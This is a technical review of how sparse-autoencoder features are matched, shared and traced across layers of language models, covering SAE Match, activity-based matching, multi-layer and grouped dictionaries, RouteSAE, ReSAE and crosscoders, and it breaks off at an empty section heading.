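Nothing in training ties latent 500 of one dictionary to latent 500 of another. Shuffling the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way renumbers the latents without changing the reconstructions. Training also starts from random directions, and the loss has many local minima, so two dictionaries can end up with different latents even when trained on the same vectors.

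In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries from separate training runs on the same MLP of Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction both matched the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per dictionary, the figure was 30%.

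Comparisons between layers need this baseline as much as comparisons between sites do, but none of the three main methods for matching layers included one.

Here is an invented case with three latents in each of two neighbouring layers, A and B. The entries are the cosine similarities between decoder directions.

| | B1: French | B2: legal language | B3: a question mark comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
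| A1: court cases | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A2: French | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A3: contracts | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The French latent has moved from second place to first, two legal latents have merged into one, and B3 is new. Pairing the latents by number would not show these changes.

### Matching by weights

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced a method called *SAE Match*. It pairs every latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the next, choosing the permutation $\pi$ that makes the total squared distance between their weights as small as possible. For the decoders alone, this is

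$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \lVert d_i^A - d_{\pi(i)}^B \rVert^2$$

For directions of length one, each squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. In the toy case, pairing by number gives a total of 5.4. The best permutation pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.1. It has to pair the contracts latent with the question-mark latent, despite a cosine of 0.1, because the legal-language latent is already paired with A1. A permutation gives every latent a partner, so the share of latents with a partner is always 100%, and the match has to be judged by how similar the partners are.

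The dictionaries in this study, from Gemma Scope, also have a threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. The residual stream's vectors get longer with depth, and the thresholds grow with them, while the decoder directions keep the same length. *Folding* moves each threshold into the weights:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i d_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1$$

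Folding leaves the dictionary's output unchanged. For example, a latent with a threshold of 2 and an activity of 4 has an activity of 2 and a decoder vector of length 2 after folding. If its partner in the next layer has a threshold of 3, passing on the folded activity gives a contribution of $2 \times 3 = 6$, which accounts for the longer vectors in that layer. Without folding, the contribution would still be 4.

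Folding should matter less for finding the pairs. With folded decoders, the winning permutation is the one with the largest value of

$$\sum_i \theta_i^A\,\theta_{\pi(i)}^B \cos(d_i^A, d_{\pi(i)}^B)$$

If every threshold at layer B were 50% higher, this sum would rise by 50% for every permutation, so the best permutation would stay the same. Only differences between latents within a layer can change the pairing. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues later found the same for layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B. Folding had almost no effect on finding the permutation unless they included the encoder biases, although it helped when they passed activities from one dictionary to the other.

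Balagansky and colleagues found that folding gave better matches, both by squared distance and by a language model's ratings. However, they measured the distance between folded weights, which is the quantity that folded matching minimises, so only the ratings are independent evidence.

The comparison used residual-stream dictionaries of about 16,000 latents across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini read the published descriptions of matched latents and judged whether they meant the same thing. Almost none did in the early layers, but the share of matches with the same meaning started to rise after layer 10. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity faded gradually but remained noticeable for about five layers.

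Balagansky and colleagues attribute the failure in early layers to uneven sparsity. The dictionaries for layers 0 to 4 have L0s of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125, and replacing some of them with dictionaries of more similar L0 improved the results. But uneven sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings were still poor from layer 5 to layer 9, where L0 stays between 68 and 73. The descriptions may be worse in those layers, or the features may really change faster.

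They also tested the matches by encoding the stream after one layer, replacing each active latent with its match in the next layer's dictionary, and decoding with that dictionary, skipping the next layer's computation. Beyond layer 10, this reduced the model's performance only slightly. But the test is easy to pass because neighbouring stream vectors are so similar. Reusing the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked about as well in later layers and better in early ones.

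Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's creators that every Gemma Scope dictionary used the same random seed, and they think SAE Match's positive results probably depend on this. Pairing latents by number gave a high error, so the shared seed did not keep the numbering aligned, but it could still have led training at neighbouring layers towards similar sets of latents.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports much lower figures for Geneformer, a transformer for gene activity in single cells. Only 2–3% of latents match one in the adjacent layer by decoder similarity, and no latent from layer 0 lasts beyond layer 11. Without a baseline from two training runs at the same layer, it is unclear how much of this turnover comes from the model and how much from variation between runs.

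### Matching by activity

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared latents by when they are active rather than by their direction. They used Bloom's residual-stream dictionaries for GPT-2 small and computed four measures for every pair of latents in adjacent layers over 10 million tokens.

To see how the measures differ, suppose that in 1,000 tokens of text, the court-case latent is active on 40 and the contract latent on 20 others. The legal-language latent in the next layer is active on all 60. For simplicity, each latent is either on or off.

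| Measure | Definition | Court cases to legal language | Contracts to legal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | How often the later latent is active when the earlier one is | 100% | 100% |
| Necessity | How often the earlier latent is active when the later one is | 67% | 33% |
| Jaccard similarity | Tokens with both active, divided by tokens with either active | 67% | 33% |
| Pearson correlation | Linear correlation of their activities | 0.81 | 0.57 |

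Balcells and colleagues call a latent "passed through" if its correlation with a latent in the next layer is at least 0.95. Otherwise it "disappears", and a latent with no such partner in the previous layer "appears". If latents for court cases and contracts merge into one for legal language, the first two count as disappearing and the merged latent counts as appearing, although it is active wherever either of them was. The counts of latents that appear and disappear therefore include mergers and splits.

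In GPT-2 small, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers. Other latents lasted much longer. A latent for "panic", for example, had a close copy in every layer from 0 to 5, and each copy correlated at 0.96 or more with the next.

The two studies used different models and different tests, and a correlation of 0.95 is a strict requirement, which may explain why the 80% seems to conflict with the better matching in Gemma 2's later layers. Balcells and colleagues chose the 0.95 threshold by checking how correlated two latents had to be before they seemed to mean the same thing, based on descriptions by GPT-3.5. Some of these descriptions were wrong. For example, a latent for the words "pad" and "pads" was described as being about padding and cushioning.

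A feature might also persist in the model while the next dictionary fails to represent it. To test this, Balcells and colleagues projected the next layer's reconstruction error onto the direction of each latent that had disappeared. They found no sign of the missing latents in the error, and suggest that the features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged. The test can't distinguish a feature that the model has removed from one that the next dictionary expresses through several other latents. Removal seems less likely in most cases, since a later component can remove a feature from the residual stream only by writing the opposite vector.

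Sufficiency and necessity also reveal relations that a one-to-one match would hide. In the toy case, either legal latent is sufficient for B2, so B2 resembles an OR gate. Balcells and colleagues found a real example in which two layer-0 latents for names containing "Life", such as MetLife Stadium, both lead to a layer-1 latent for "Life". Other latents resemble AND gates. A layer-2 latent for Estonia was active almost only when two layer-1 latents were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones.

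Some latents seem to become more specialised in later layers. One in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related latent in layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. The difference may come from a change in the model, or the layer-4 dictionary may just divide the same feature more finely.

Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the earlier latent in a correlated pair affects the later one. For each pair of layers, they sampled pairs of latents, switched off the earlier latent while keeping the reconstruction error in place, and measured the change in the later one. The average effect rose with all four measures, most weakly with Jaccard similarity, so correlation is a rough guide to cause. The test may miss some causes, because when two earlier latents can each activate a later one, removing either alone may change nothing.

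### Tracing where a latent came from

Neither method can identify the component that wrote a new feature. Laptev and colleagues address this by adding dictionaries for the MLP and attention outputs. For each residual-stream latent in Gemma 2 2B, they find the most similar decoder direction in the dictionaries for the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's MLP output and the current layer's attention output. They had to train their own attention dictionaries because Gemma Scope's were trained on the concatenated head outputs, whose 2,048 coordinates can't be compared directly with the residual stream's 2,304.

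| Similarity to previous residual stream | Similarity to MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Passed on |
| High | High | Already present, then processed by this layer |
| Low | High | Newly written by this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

In the toy case, B3's closest match in the previous layer has a cosine of only 0.2. If an MLP-output latent matched it at 0.95, B3 would count as newly written. The method lets several latents share a partner, so it doesn't force bad pairs as SAE Match does. For layers 14 and 15, it also gave better reconstructions than the permutation. But it keeps only the closest match, so it would trace B2 back to court cases and lose the link to contracts.

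Laptev and colleagues then checked which of the matched latents were active together on four kinds of text. After about layer 16, a growing proportion of latents came only from the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer came only from the MLP. This suggests that later layers form fewer new features. But the largest group of latents had no active match anywhere. Latents also moved between groups from one token to another, so a latent that is "newly written" on one token may not be on others. Few latents traced back to attention, possibly because the attention dictionaries were poorly trained. With Llama Scope, attention accounted for more.

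To test whether the matches were causal, they removed a matched latent's contribution at layers 6, 12 and 18 and recorded whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. When several matched latents were active, removing one had less effect, and switching the later latent off usually required removing them all. The later latent often stayed on even with no matched latent active, so the method misses some causes.

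Linking these matches from layer to layer gives a *flow graph*, which can mislead when it spans many layers. One graph starts from a particle-physics latent at layer 24 and ends at a layer-0 latent for neglect or care in families. Every latent has a closest match, so a chain can reach layer 0 even if its latents are no longer related. In one of their steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues cut the chain wherever the similarity to the previous residual-stream latent fell below 0.5. That rule would end the physics chain at layer 17, where the similarity is 0.48.

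### What a match leaves open

Direction and activity are separate properties. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or always be active together and have perpendicular directions. If the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map $J$, the similarity of their effects on the output is

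$$s_{\text{causal}} = \rho \times \cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k)$$

where $\rho$ measures how far their activities coincide. With $\rho = 0.9$ and a cosine of 0.2 after the map, the causal similarity is only 0.18.

That result is for two dictionaries at one site. Latents in different layers can match perfectly in direction and activity and still have different roles. In the earlier example, the residual-stream dictionaries for layers 8 and 9 both have a latent for the legal-language feature that the layer-9 MLP uses. Removing the layer-8 latent would stop the MLP from using the feature, but removing the layer-9 latent would not, because the MLP has already run by that point.

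A latent can also affect a later latent strongly even when their decoder directions are not very similar. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for combinations of three latents in Pythia-160M: a residual-stream latent after layer 7, an MLP-output latent at layer 8, and a residual-stream latent after layer 8. They removed the MLP latent and counted the effect as strong if the final latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 combinations with strong effects, the final latent's decoder cosine similarity to each of the other two was below 0.7.

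Combinations were still much more likely to have a strong effect when the MLP latent and the final latent had a cosine of at least 0.7 (70.2%, compared with 14.5% overall). Cosine therefore identifies direct writes fairly reliably but misses most other causes. In Gemma 3 4B, between layers 21 and 22, a smaller share of strong effects (53.6%) had both cosines below 0.7, though Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked combinations. The percentages count combinations, so an influential MLP latent can be counted many times, each with a different residual-stream latent.

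Matching studies could also report effects on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have a high cosine and in how many pairs removing either feature changes the output in the same way. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs with the same effect on the output rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

Other recent work avoids matching features between dictionaries. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) runs one layer's dictionary on the residual streams of earlier layers to look for latents that are active on a base prompt but missing at the noun in a constructed phrase. In middle layers, roughly 60% of the missing latents had been active in earlier layers. This method depends on features keeping similar directions from layer to layer. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*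 (2026) proposes training each layer's sparse features to predict those of the next layer, working backwards from the model's output. The connections between layers then don't have to be inferred from separately trained dictionaries.

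## Can one dictionary be shared by many layers?

If several layers share one dictionary, researchers don't have to match latents between layers, because latent 500 is the same latent wherever it is active. But one set of latents then has to describe layers whose contents may differ a lot.

In 2021, Yun and colleagues used sparse coding to learn a dictionary shared across BERT's layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, learned a shared dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, which they call a *multi-layer SAE*. It is an ordinary autoencoder with a single hidden layer, and "multi-layer" refers to the transformer layers that supply its training data.

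### Stacking the layers or concatenating them

A model with 12 layers and residual-stream vectors of 768 numbers produces 12,000 vectors from a text of 1,000 tokens. Lawson and colleagues treat each vector as a separate training example, so the encoder always receives 768 numbers, without a label for the layer. Concatenating each token's 12 vectors would instead give 1,000 examples of 9,216 numbers.

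Lawson and colleagues began with concatenation but gave it up. Each latent would have had a single activation across all layers, so they could not have plotted how it changes with depth. Encoding a token would also have required its vectors from every layer, which would have made it harder to measure reconstruction at a single layer. Finally, a token's early vectors mostly hold the word and its position, while later ones can describe the surrounding text, and it isn't obvious that one sparse description should cover both. They accept that concatenation might be better at finding features that several layers build together, which crosscoders are designed to find.

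*fmxcoders* (2026) lists multi-layer SAEs among the methods that align separate dictionaries after training. This is a mistake, because a multi-layer SAE has only one dictionary.

Residual-stream vectors get longer with depth, so an ordinary squared-error loss would give the last layers the most weight. Lawson and colleagues avoid this by standardising the vectors and using the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as the reconstruction loss.

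### Reconstruction and cost

Their default dictionary has 64 latents for each dimension of the model's vectors, with 32 active at a time. They trained most of them on 1 billion tokens. These are the average scores, including the rise in the model's loss when a reconstruction replaces one layer's residual stream:

| Model | FVU | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.432 |
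| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.095 | 0.404 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

Some of these losses are high. Bloom's separate dictionaries for GPT-2 small raise its loss by less than 0.3 at every layer, compared with an average of 0.759 here. But Bloom used different text, allowed more than 32 active latents at most layers, and didn't cover the residual stream after the final layer.

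Lawson and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison on the three smallest Pythia models and trained single-layer dictionaries with the same settings. Each single-layer dictionary did best on its own layer. The shared dictionary performed nearly as well as the matching single-layer dictionary, and its performance varied less from layer to layer. They left out the final layer because its vectors hold only the model's next-token prediction and have a different structure.

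For Pythia-160M, a shared dictionary of 49,152 latents did about as well as twelve separate dictionaries with nearly 590,000 latents in total. The shared dictionary has far fewer parameters to store and latents to explain. But training it takes about as much compute as training all twelve separate dictionaries on the same tokens, because each token supplies 12 vectors, one from each layer.

### Do latents stay active from layer to layer?

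Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay active in later ones, because the residual stream preserves what earlier layers added to it. Over 10 million tokens, many latents were active at several layers, but on a single prompt most were active at only one.

To measure this, they treat the layer $L$ as a random variable. For latent $J$ at token $T$, each layer's probability is its share of the latent's total activity there. If the activity is 3 at layer 4 and 1 at layer 5, the probabilities are 75% and 25%. They then compute two ratios:

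$$R_{\text{many tokens}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad R_{\text{one token}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

Here is an invented eight-layer model with two latents, each active on two tokens and equally strong at the layers listed:

| Latent | Layers on one token | Layers on another token | Mean layer | Variance over both tokens |
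|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 5 and 6 | 3.5 | 4.25 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 7 and 8 | 5.5 | 4.25 |

The variance over both latents together is 5.25, so the many-token ratio is $4.25/5.25 \approx 81\%$. On any one token, each latent is active at two neighbouring layers, with a variance of 0.25, so the one-token ratio is $0.25/4.25 \approx 6\%$. If both latents instead switched on at layer 3 and stayed equally active through layer 8 on every token, both ratios would be 100%.

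The real models resemble the table. The many-token ratio was between 54% and 88%, broadly rising with model size, while the one-token ratio was roughly 1% to 10%. If the layers had simply divided the dictionary between them, the many-token ratio would be close to zero, so they have not. Lawson and colleagues also looked for near-copies of the same latent used at different layers, and found few pairs with very similar decoder directions.

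The effect of dictionary width on sharing is less clear. Wider dictionaries have a higher many-token ratio, but their average latent is active at fewer layers.

A feature may persist through more layers than its latent's brief activity on a single token suggests. Only 32 latents can be active for each vector, and standardising rescales the vectors to a common size, so a feature of fixed length becomes weaker as the original vectors grow. Suppose the legal-language feature has a length of 4. That is a fifth of the length of a vector of length 20, but only a twentieth of a later vector of length 80. Thirty-two stronger latents could then displace it, even though the model still carries the feature. Lawson and colleagues' own explanation is drift in the representations and perhaps the increasing size of each layer's changes.

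Another possible reason is that the model stores the same feature along different directions at different layers. To test this, they used the *tuned lens*, a set of learned affine maps that translate each layer's vectors into the coordinates of the final layer. They applied the map before the encoder and inverted it after the decoder. The many-token ratio fell to 37–41%, although they had expected more sharing. The one-token ratio rose, but the heatmaps changed only modestly.

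The maps also had inconsistent effects on delta loss. It fell from 0.565 to 0.274 in Pythia-70M and from 0.432 to −0.080 in Pythia-160M, but doubled to 0.827 in Pythia-410M. The negative value means that the reconstruction slightly improved the model's predictions. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, not to align features, so a different map might still reveal more sharing.

### One dictionary for each group of similar layers

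A shared dictionary should work best where the layers' vectors are most alike. Lawson and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors, computed after subtracting each layer's mean, increases with model size.

The first two layers can be less alike than later pairs of neighbouring layers. In GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues found a subspace alignment of only 0.26 between layers 0 and 1, but over 0.9 between later neighbours. In Gemma 2 2B, the alignment between layers 0 and 1 was 0.23. A dictionary shared by the first two layers of these models would have to cover two rather different sets of directions.

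Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, use similarity to decide which layers should share a dictionary. They measure the angle between two layers' vectors on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 0.5 means perpendicular. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the average angular distance between every pair of layers, using 10 million tokens.
2. Start with each layer in its own group, then repeatedly merge the two groups for which the largest distance between any two members is smallest.
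3. For each possible number of groups, find the largest distance within each group and average these distances over the groups.
4. Choose the smallest number of groups for which the average is below 0.2. Beyond roughly that point, reconstruction gets worse more quickly.
5. Train one dictionary per group, taking each training vector from a randomly chosen layer of the group.

The layer-grouping method always gives the model's last layer its own dictionary because that layer's reconstruction errors follow a different pattern. In Pythia-160M, it divides the other eleven layers into six groups: 0–1, 2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10. If all eleven formed one group, the largest angular distance between layers would be 0.45, which means their activations would be nearly perpendicular. Using a single dictionary for all eleven also gave the worst results of the options tested, for both reconstruction and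 the model's loss.

This method does save compute, because each group's dictionary sees 1 billion vectors in total, the same number as a single-layer dictionary. With $A$ for the cost of computing the activations, $T$ for the cost of training one dictionary, $L$ for the number of layers and $G$ for the number of groups, the saving is

$$1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT}$$

Ghilardi and colleagues compared their groups with two alternatives of equal cost: groups of nearly equal size, and a smaller dictionary for every layer. The loss figures in this table are percentage increases:

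| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Compute saved | 42.5% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| FVU, groups of similar layers | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.182 |
| FVU, equal-sized groups | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.189 |
| FVU, smaller dictionaries | 0.115 | 0.146 | 0.188 |
| Rise in loss, groups of similar layers | 6.01% | 5.94% | 6.43% |
| Rise in loss, equal-sized groups | 5.40% | 6.01% | 6.63% |
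| Rise in loss, smaller dictionaries | 7.37% | 7.10% | 8.10% |

Grouping layers by similarity increased FVU by about 0.015 and the rise in loss by about 0.62 percentage points compared with training a full-sized dictionary for every layer. Both increases are fairly small given that grouping halved the compute.

Grouping layers by measured angles adds little, since equal-sized groups did almost as well, and better on loss in Pythia-160M. The comparison with smaller dictionaries matters more because it suggests that a fixed budget is better used on one wide dictionary for a few similar layers than on a narrow one for each layer.

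In samples of 64 latents per dictionary, Gemini 2.0 Flash could explain the grouped latents about as well as those from separate dictionaries. Grouped latents were typically most active at one layer and less active at its neighbours. They were active across more layers in the larger models, where the vectors at neighbouring layers are more similar. But the tests cover only three small Pythia models, always with 128 active latents, so the threshold of 0.2 may not suit a recent model.

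### Choosing a layer for each token

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, also train one dictionary for many layers, but it encodes only one layer's vector per token. Their design, *RouteSAE*, adds a small *router* that picks the layer:

1. Add up the token's residual-stream vectors from all the candidate layers.
2. Multiply the sum by a learned matrix, which gives one score per layer.
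3. Turn the scores into probabilities $p_i$ with a softmax.
4. Take the layer $i^*$ with the highest probability, and multiply its vector by that probability.
5. Encode and reconstruct the result with an ordinary TopK autoencoder.

The autoencoder's input is therefore

$$x_{\text{route}} = p_{i^*}\,x_{i^*}$$

Picking the highest probability gives the router no useful gradient, so the method multiplies by $p_{i^*}$, which provides one and lets the router and the dictionary train together. The router adds fewer than 20,000 parameters to a dictionary of about 67 million.

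Shi and colleagues tested RouteSAE on layers 3 to 11 of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with 16,384 latents and 100 million training tokens. Their main baseline was a TopK dictionary for layer 11 alone. They also replaced the learned router with random choices. GPT-4o rated the interpretability of 100 latents per dictionary from 1 to 5.

| Design | Normalised squared error | Latents that passed the activity filter | Interpretability |
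|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, layer 11 | about 0.15 | over 3,000 | from over 4.0 down to about 3.7 |
| RouteSAE | about 0.18 | over 4,000 | over 4.4 |
| Random routing | about 0.25 | sometimes more than RouteSAE | between the other two |

With 64 active latents, RouteSAE had 22.5% more latents that passed the filter than the baseline, and its rating was 22.3% higher. To pass, a latent only had to activate above 15 in at least four passages, so the count depends on how strongly each dictionary's latents activate and doesn't directly measure interpretability. Random routing also produced high counts, which suggests that some of the gain comes from training on several layers rather than from choosing the right one.

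Replacing the original vector with RouteSAE's reconstruction also changed the model's predictions less than using the baseline's reconstruction did. Shi and colleagues conclude that the best layer to replace is the one where a feature is most active. But they replaced the router's chosen layer for RouteSAE and layer 11 for the baseline, and the same proportional error can affect predictions very differently at different depths. A fairer comparison would use separate dictionaries for layers 3 to 11, each applied when the router chooses its layer.

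The router is trained to reduce reconstruction error, which it could do by giving more weight to layers that are easy to reconstruct. Its training doesn't directly reward finding the layer where a feature peaks. The router didn't simply favour the shallow layers, since its weights were highest at both ends of the range, but this doesn't show that it found the peaks.

The design also makes interventions awkward. The router needs the vectors from all the candidate layers before it can choose one, so by the time it chooses layer 5, the model has already run as far as layer 11. Changing layer 5 then requires running the model again from layer 5. The newer *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses RouteSAE as a baseline on the same layers of the same model.

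### Training each layer on what an earlier one can't predict

A third response to the similarity between layers is to keep separate dictionaries but remove what they would have in common. This is the idea behind Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*. They choose a few layers, fit an affine map from each chosen layer to the next, and train the later dictionary only on what the map fails to predict. With $h_m$ for the residual stream at the $m$th chosen layer, the training target is

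$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m)$$

To reconstruct the full vector, they apply the map to the previous layer's reconstruction and add the new dictionary's output $\hat r_{m+1}$:

$$\hat h_{m+1} = A_m \hat h_m + c_m + \hat r_{m+1}$$

In the legal-language example, the map can carry the feature from one chosen layer to the next, so the later dictionary can represent other things. However, the map also removes anything new that depends linearly on the earlier layer. If a later layer always wrote a second vector in proportion to the legal feature, that vector might never reach the dictionary, even though the model had only just computed it.

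The method should help most when reconstructions replace several layers in the same run, because each replacement changes the input to the next dictionary. For example, if a coordinate is 4 at one chosen layer and 5 at the next, a map that multiplies by 0.9 and adds 0.2 predicts 3.8, and the dictionary trains on the remaining 1.2. If the first layer's reconstruction is 3.5 and the model passes the change on exactly as the map predicts, the later value becomes 4.55 and the prediction becomes 3.35, so the difference is still 1.2. An ordinary dictionary would receive 4.55 instead of the 5 it had trained on.

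Poduval and colleagues compared this method with ordinary dictionaries for the same layers, with 65,536 latents each. They replaced all the chosen layers at once in two ways. In *teacher-forced* replacement, each dictionary encodes the original model's vectors. In *online* replacement, each dictionary encodes vectors that earlier replacements have already changed, as in a real intervention.

The Pythia-1.4B experiment used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. ReSAE explained less of the original variance than ordinary dictionaries at every sparsity level (78.0% to 86.4%, against 82.3% to 90.2%), but its loss in the teacher-forced test was lower at every level. With 320 active latents per layer, its loss was 2.398, against 2.260 for the intact model. In the online test, ReSAE did better than ordinary dictionaries with 160 or 320 active latents, but worse when very few were active.

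ReSAE's advantage was larger in Gemma 2 9B. Replacing four to seven layers online, with 160 active latents each, raised the loss by 0.743 to 1.093 with ReSAE and by 1.591 to 2.371 with ordinary dictionaries. Even the ReSAE increases are large enough to harm the model's predictions considerably.

Using the same number of active latents per layer isn't quite an equal comparison, though, because a ReSAE reconstruction also contains everything passed on from the earlier dictionaries. With seven layers, the last reconstruction can use $7 \times 160 = 1{,}120$ active latents, while an ordinary dictionary has only its own 160. Comparing ReSAE with ordinary dictionaries that have more active latents at the later layers would show how much of the gain comes from the additional latents.

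Poduval and colleagues also tested whether the damage from replacing several layers together equals the sum of the damage from replacing each alone. With ordinary dictionaries, the joint damage was far below the sum. With ReSAE and 80 or more active latents, it was much closer to the sum, so single-layer tests were a better guide to the joint result.

The latents' usefulness depended on the task. On Pythia with 40 active latents, a classifier using the five best ReSAE latents reached 87.9% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for ordinary latents. On Gemma, the figures were 90.1% and 86.5%. But for removing a misleading attribute without losing useful information, ordinary dictionaries had the higher average score in all eight Pythia settings.

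ReSAE doesn't reduce the number of dictionaries, so it saves neither training compute nor parameters. Each map adds roughly 13 million parameters in Gemma 2 9B, compared with about 470 million for each dictionary.

### The designs compared

In this table, $P$ is the number of parameters in one single-layer dictionary, $L$ the number of layers, $G$ the number of groups and $M$ the number of chosen layers.

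| Design | Parameters | Activations needed to encode a token | What one can read off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries | $L \times P$ | The layer of interest | Each layer's latents, with no link between layers |
| Multi-layer SAE | $P$ | Any one layer | The same latent's activity at every layer |
| Layer groups | $G \times P$ | Any one layer | The same latent's activity within a group, with no link between groups |
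| RouteSAE | $P$ plus a small router | All candidate layers | The chosen layer and the latents active there |
| ReSAE | $M \times P$ plus $M - 1$ maps | A chosen layer and the one before it | What each chosen layer holds beyond a linear prediction |

The multi-layer SAE is the most direct way to follow one latent through the whole model. Training one SAE per group of layers has the best evidence of saving training compute, but a latent can be followed only within its group, so a researcher who wants to trace it further has to match dictionaries again.

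## Can one feature be spread over several layers?

A dictionary trained on one MLP's output can recover a feature only if that MLP writes a recognisable part of it. According to the *cross-layer superposition* hypothesis, some features don't meet this condition because several layers build them together. Chris Olah discussed this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) as a problem that remained after dictionary learning had made progress on superposition within a layer.

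Suppose the MLPs at layers 3, 4 and 5 all write along the direction for legal language. This invented table gives the amount each one writes on four kinds of text:

| Text | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Total in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Poetry | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Recipes | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| News | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The sum of the three MLPs' contributions identifies legal text perfectly, but each MLP contributes just as much on one other kind of text. Superposition within a layer works the same way, except that the feature is spread over neurons instead of layers. Each MLP's contribution is also small, so on legal text, leaving the feature out would add at most 0.16 to the squared error for any one MLP output, compared with 1 for a residual-stream reconstruction after layer 5.

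### Why several layers might write one feature

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes neighbouring layers as "almost parallel branches". The layer-5 MLP receives what layers 3 and 4 have written but doesn't have to use it. If a computation takes one step and the model has more layers than it needs steps, the model can divide the neurons for that step among several layers.

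Several layers might also write the same feature in sequence, with later layers responding to what earlier ones wrote. This is called *amplification*. The residual stream's vectors get longer with depth, so a model may have to write an old feature again at later layers to keep it detectable. Contributions of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on legal text would fit either amplification or layers working in parallel.

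### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the *crosscoder*, which learns a single set of latents for several layers. Its encoder adds up evidence from all the layers, so each latent has one activity per token:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{enc}^{l}\,x_l + b_{enc}\Big)$$

Each layer has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's vector from the shared activities:

$$\hat{x}_l = W_{dec}^{l}\,f + b_{dec}^{l}$$

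In the example, a crosscoder trained on the three MLP outputs could add the three contributions and get 1.0 for legal text and 0 for everything else. A multi-layer SAE couldn't do this, because it encodes each layer's vector separately. A crosscoder latent also has a separate decoder direction $d_i^l$ for each layer, so it can represent a feature whose direction changes with depth.

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and charges each latent for its activity, multiplied by the sum of its decoder lengths:

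$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l \lVert x_l - \hat{x}_l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \lVert d_i^l \rVert$$

One could instead join a latent's decoder vectors end to end and use the length of the result, $\sqrt{\sum_l \lVert d_i^l \rVert^2}$. The choice affects how much a latent pays for writing to many layers:

| Decoder lengths | Sum of lengths | Joint length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 at one layer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
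| 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 at three layers | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 at each of nine layers | 9.0 | 3.0 |

With the sum, a latent that writes to nine layers is penalised as much as nine single-layer latents with the same activity. The loss is therefore directly comparable with that of separate SAEs, and merging latents saves dictionary space without lowering the penalty. With the joint length, the nine-layer latent receives only a third of that penalty, which encourages spreading features over layers. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum. They found that the joint length gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active latents, but they recommend it only when layer-specific latents and comparisons with separate SAEs don't matter.

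### Crosscoders and separate dictionaries compared

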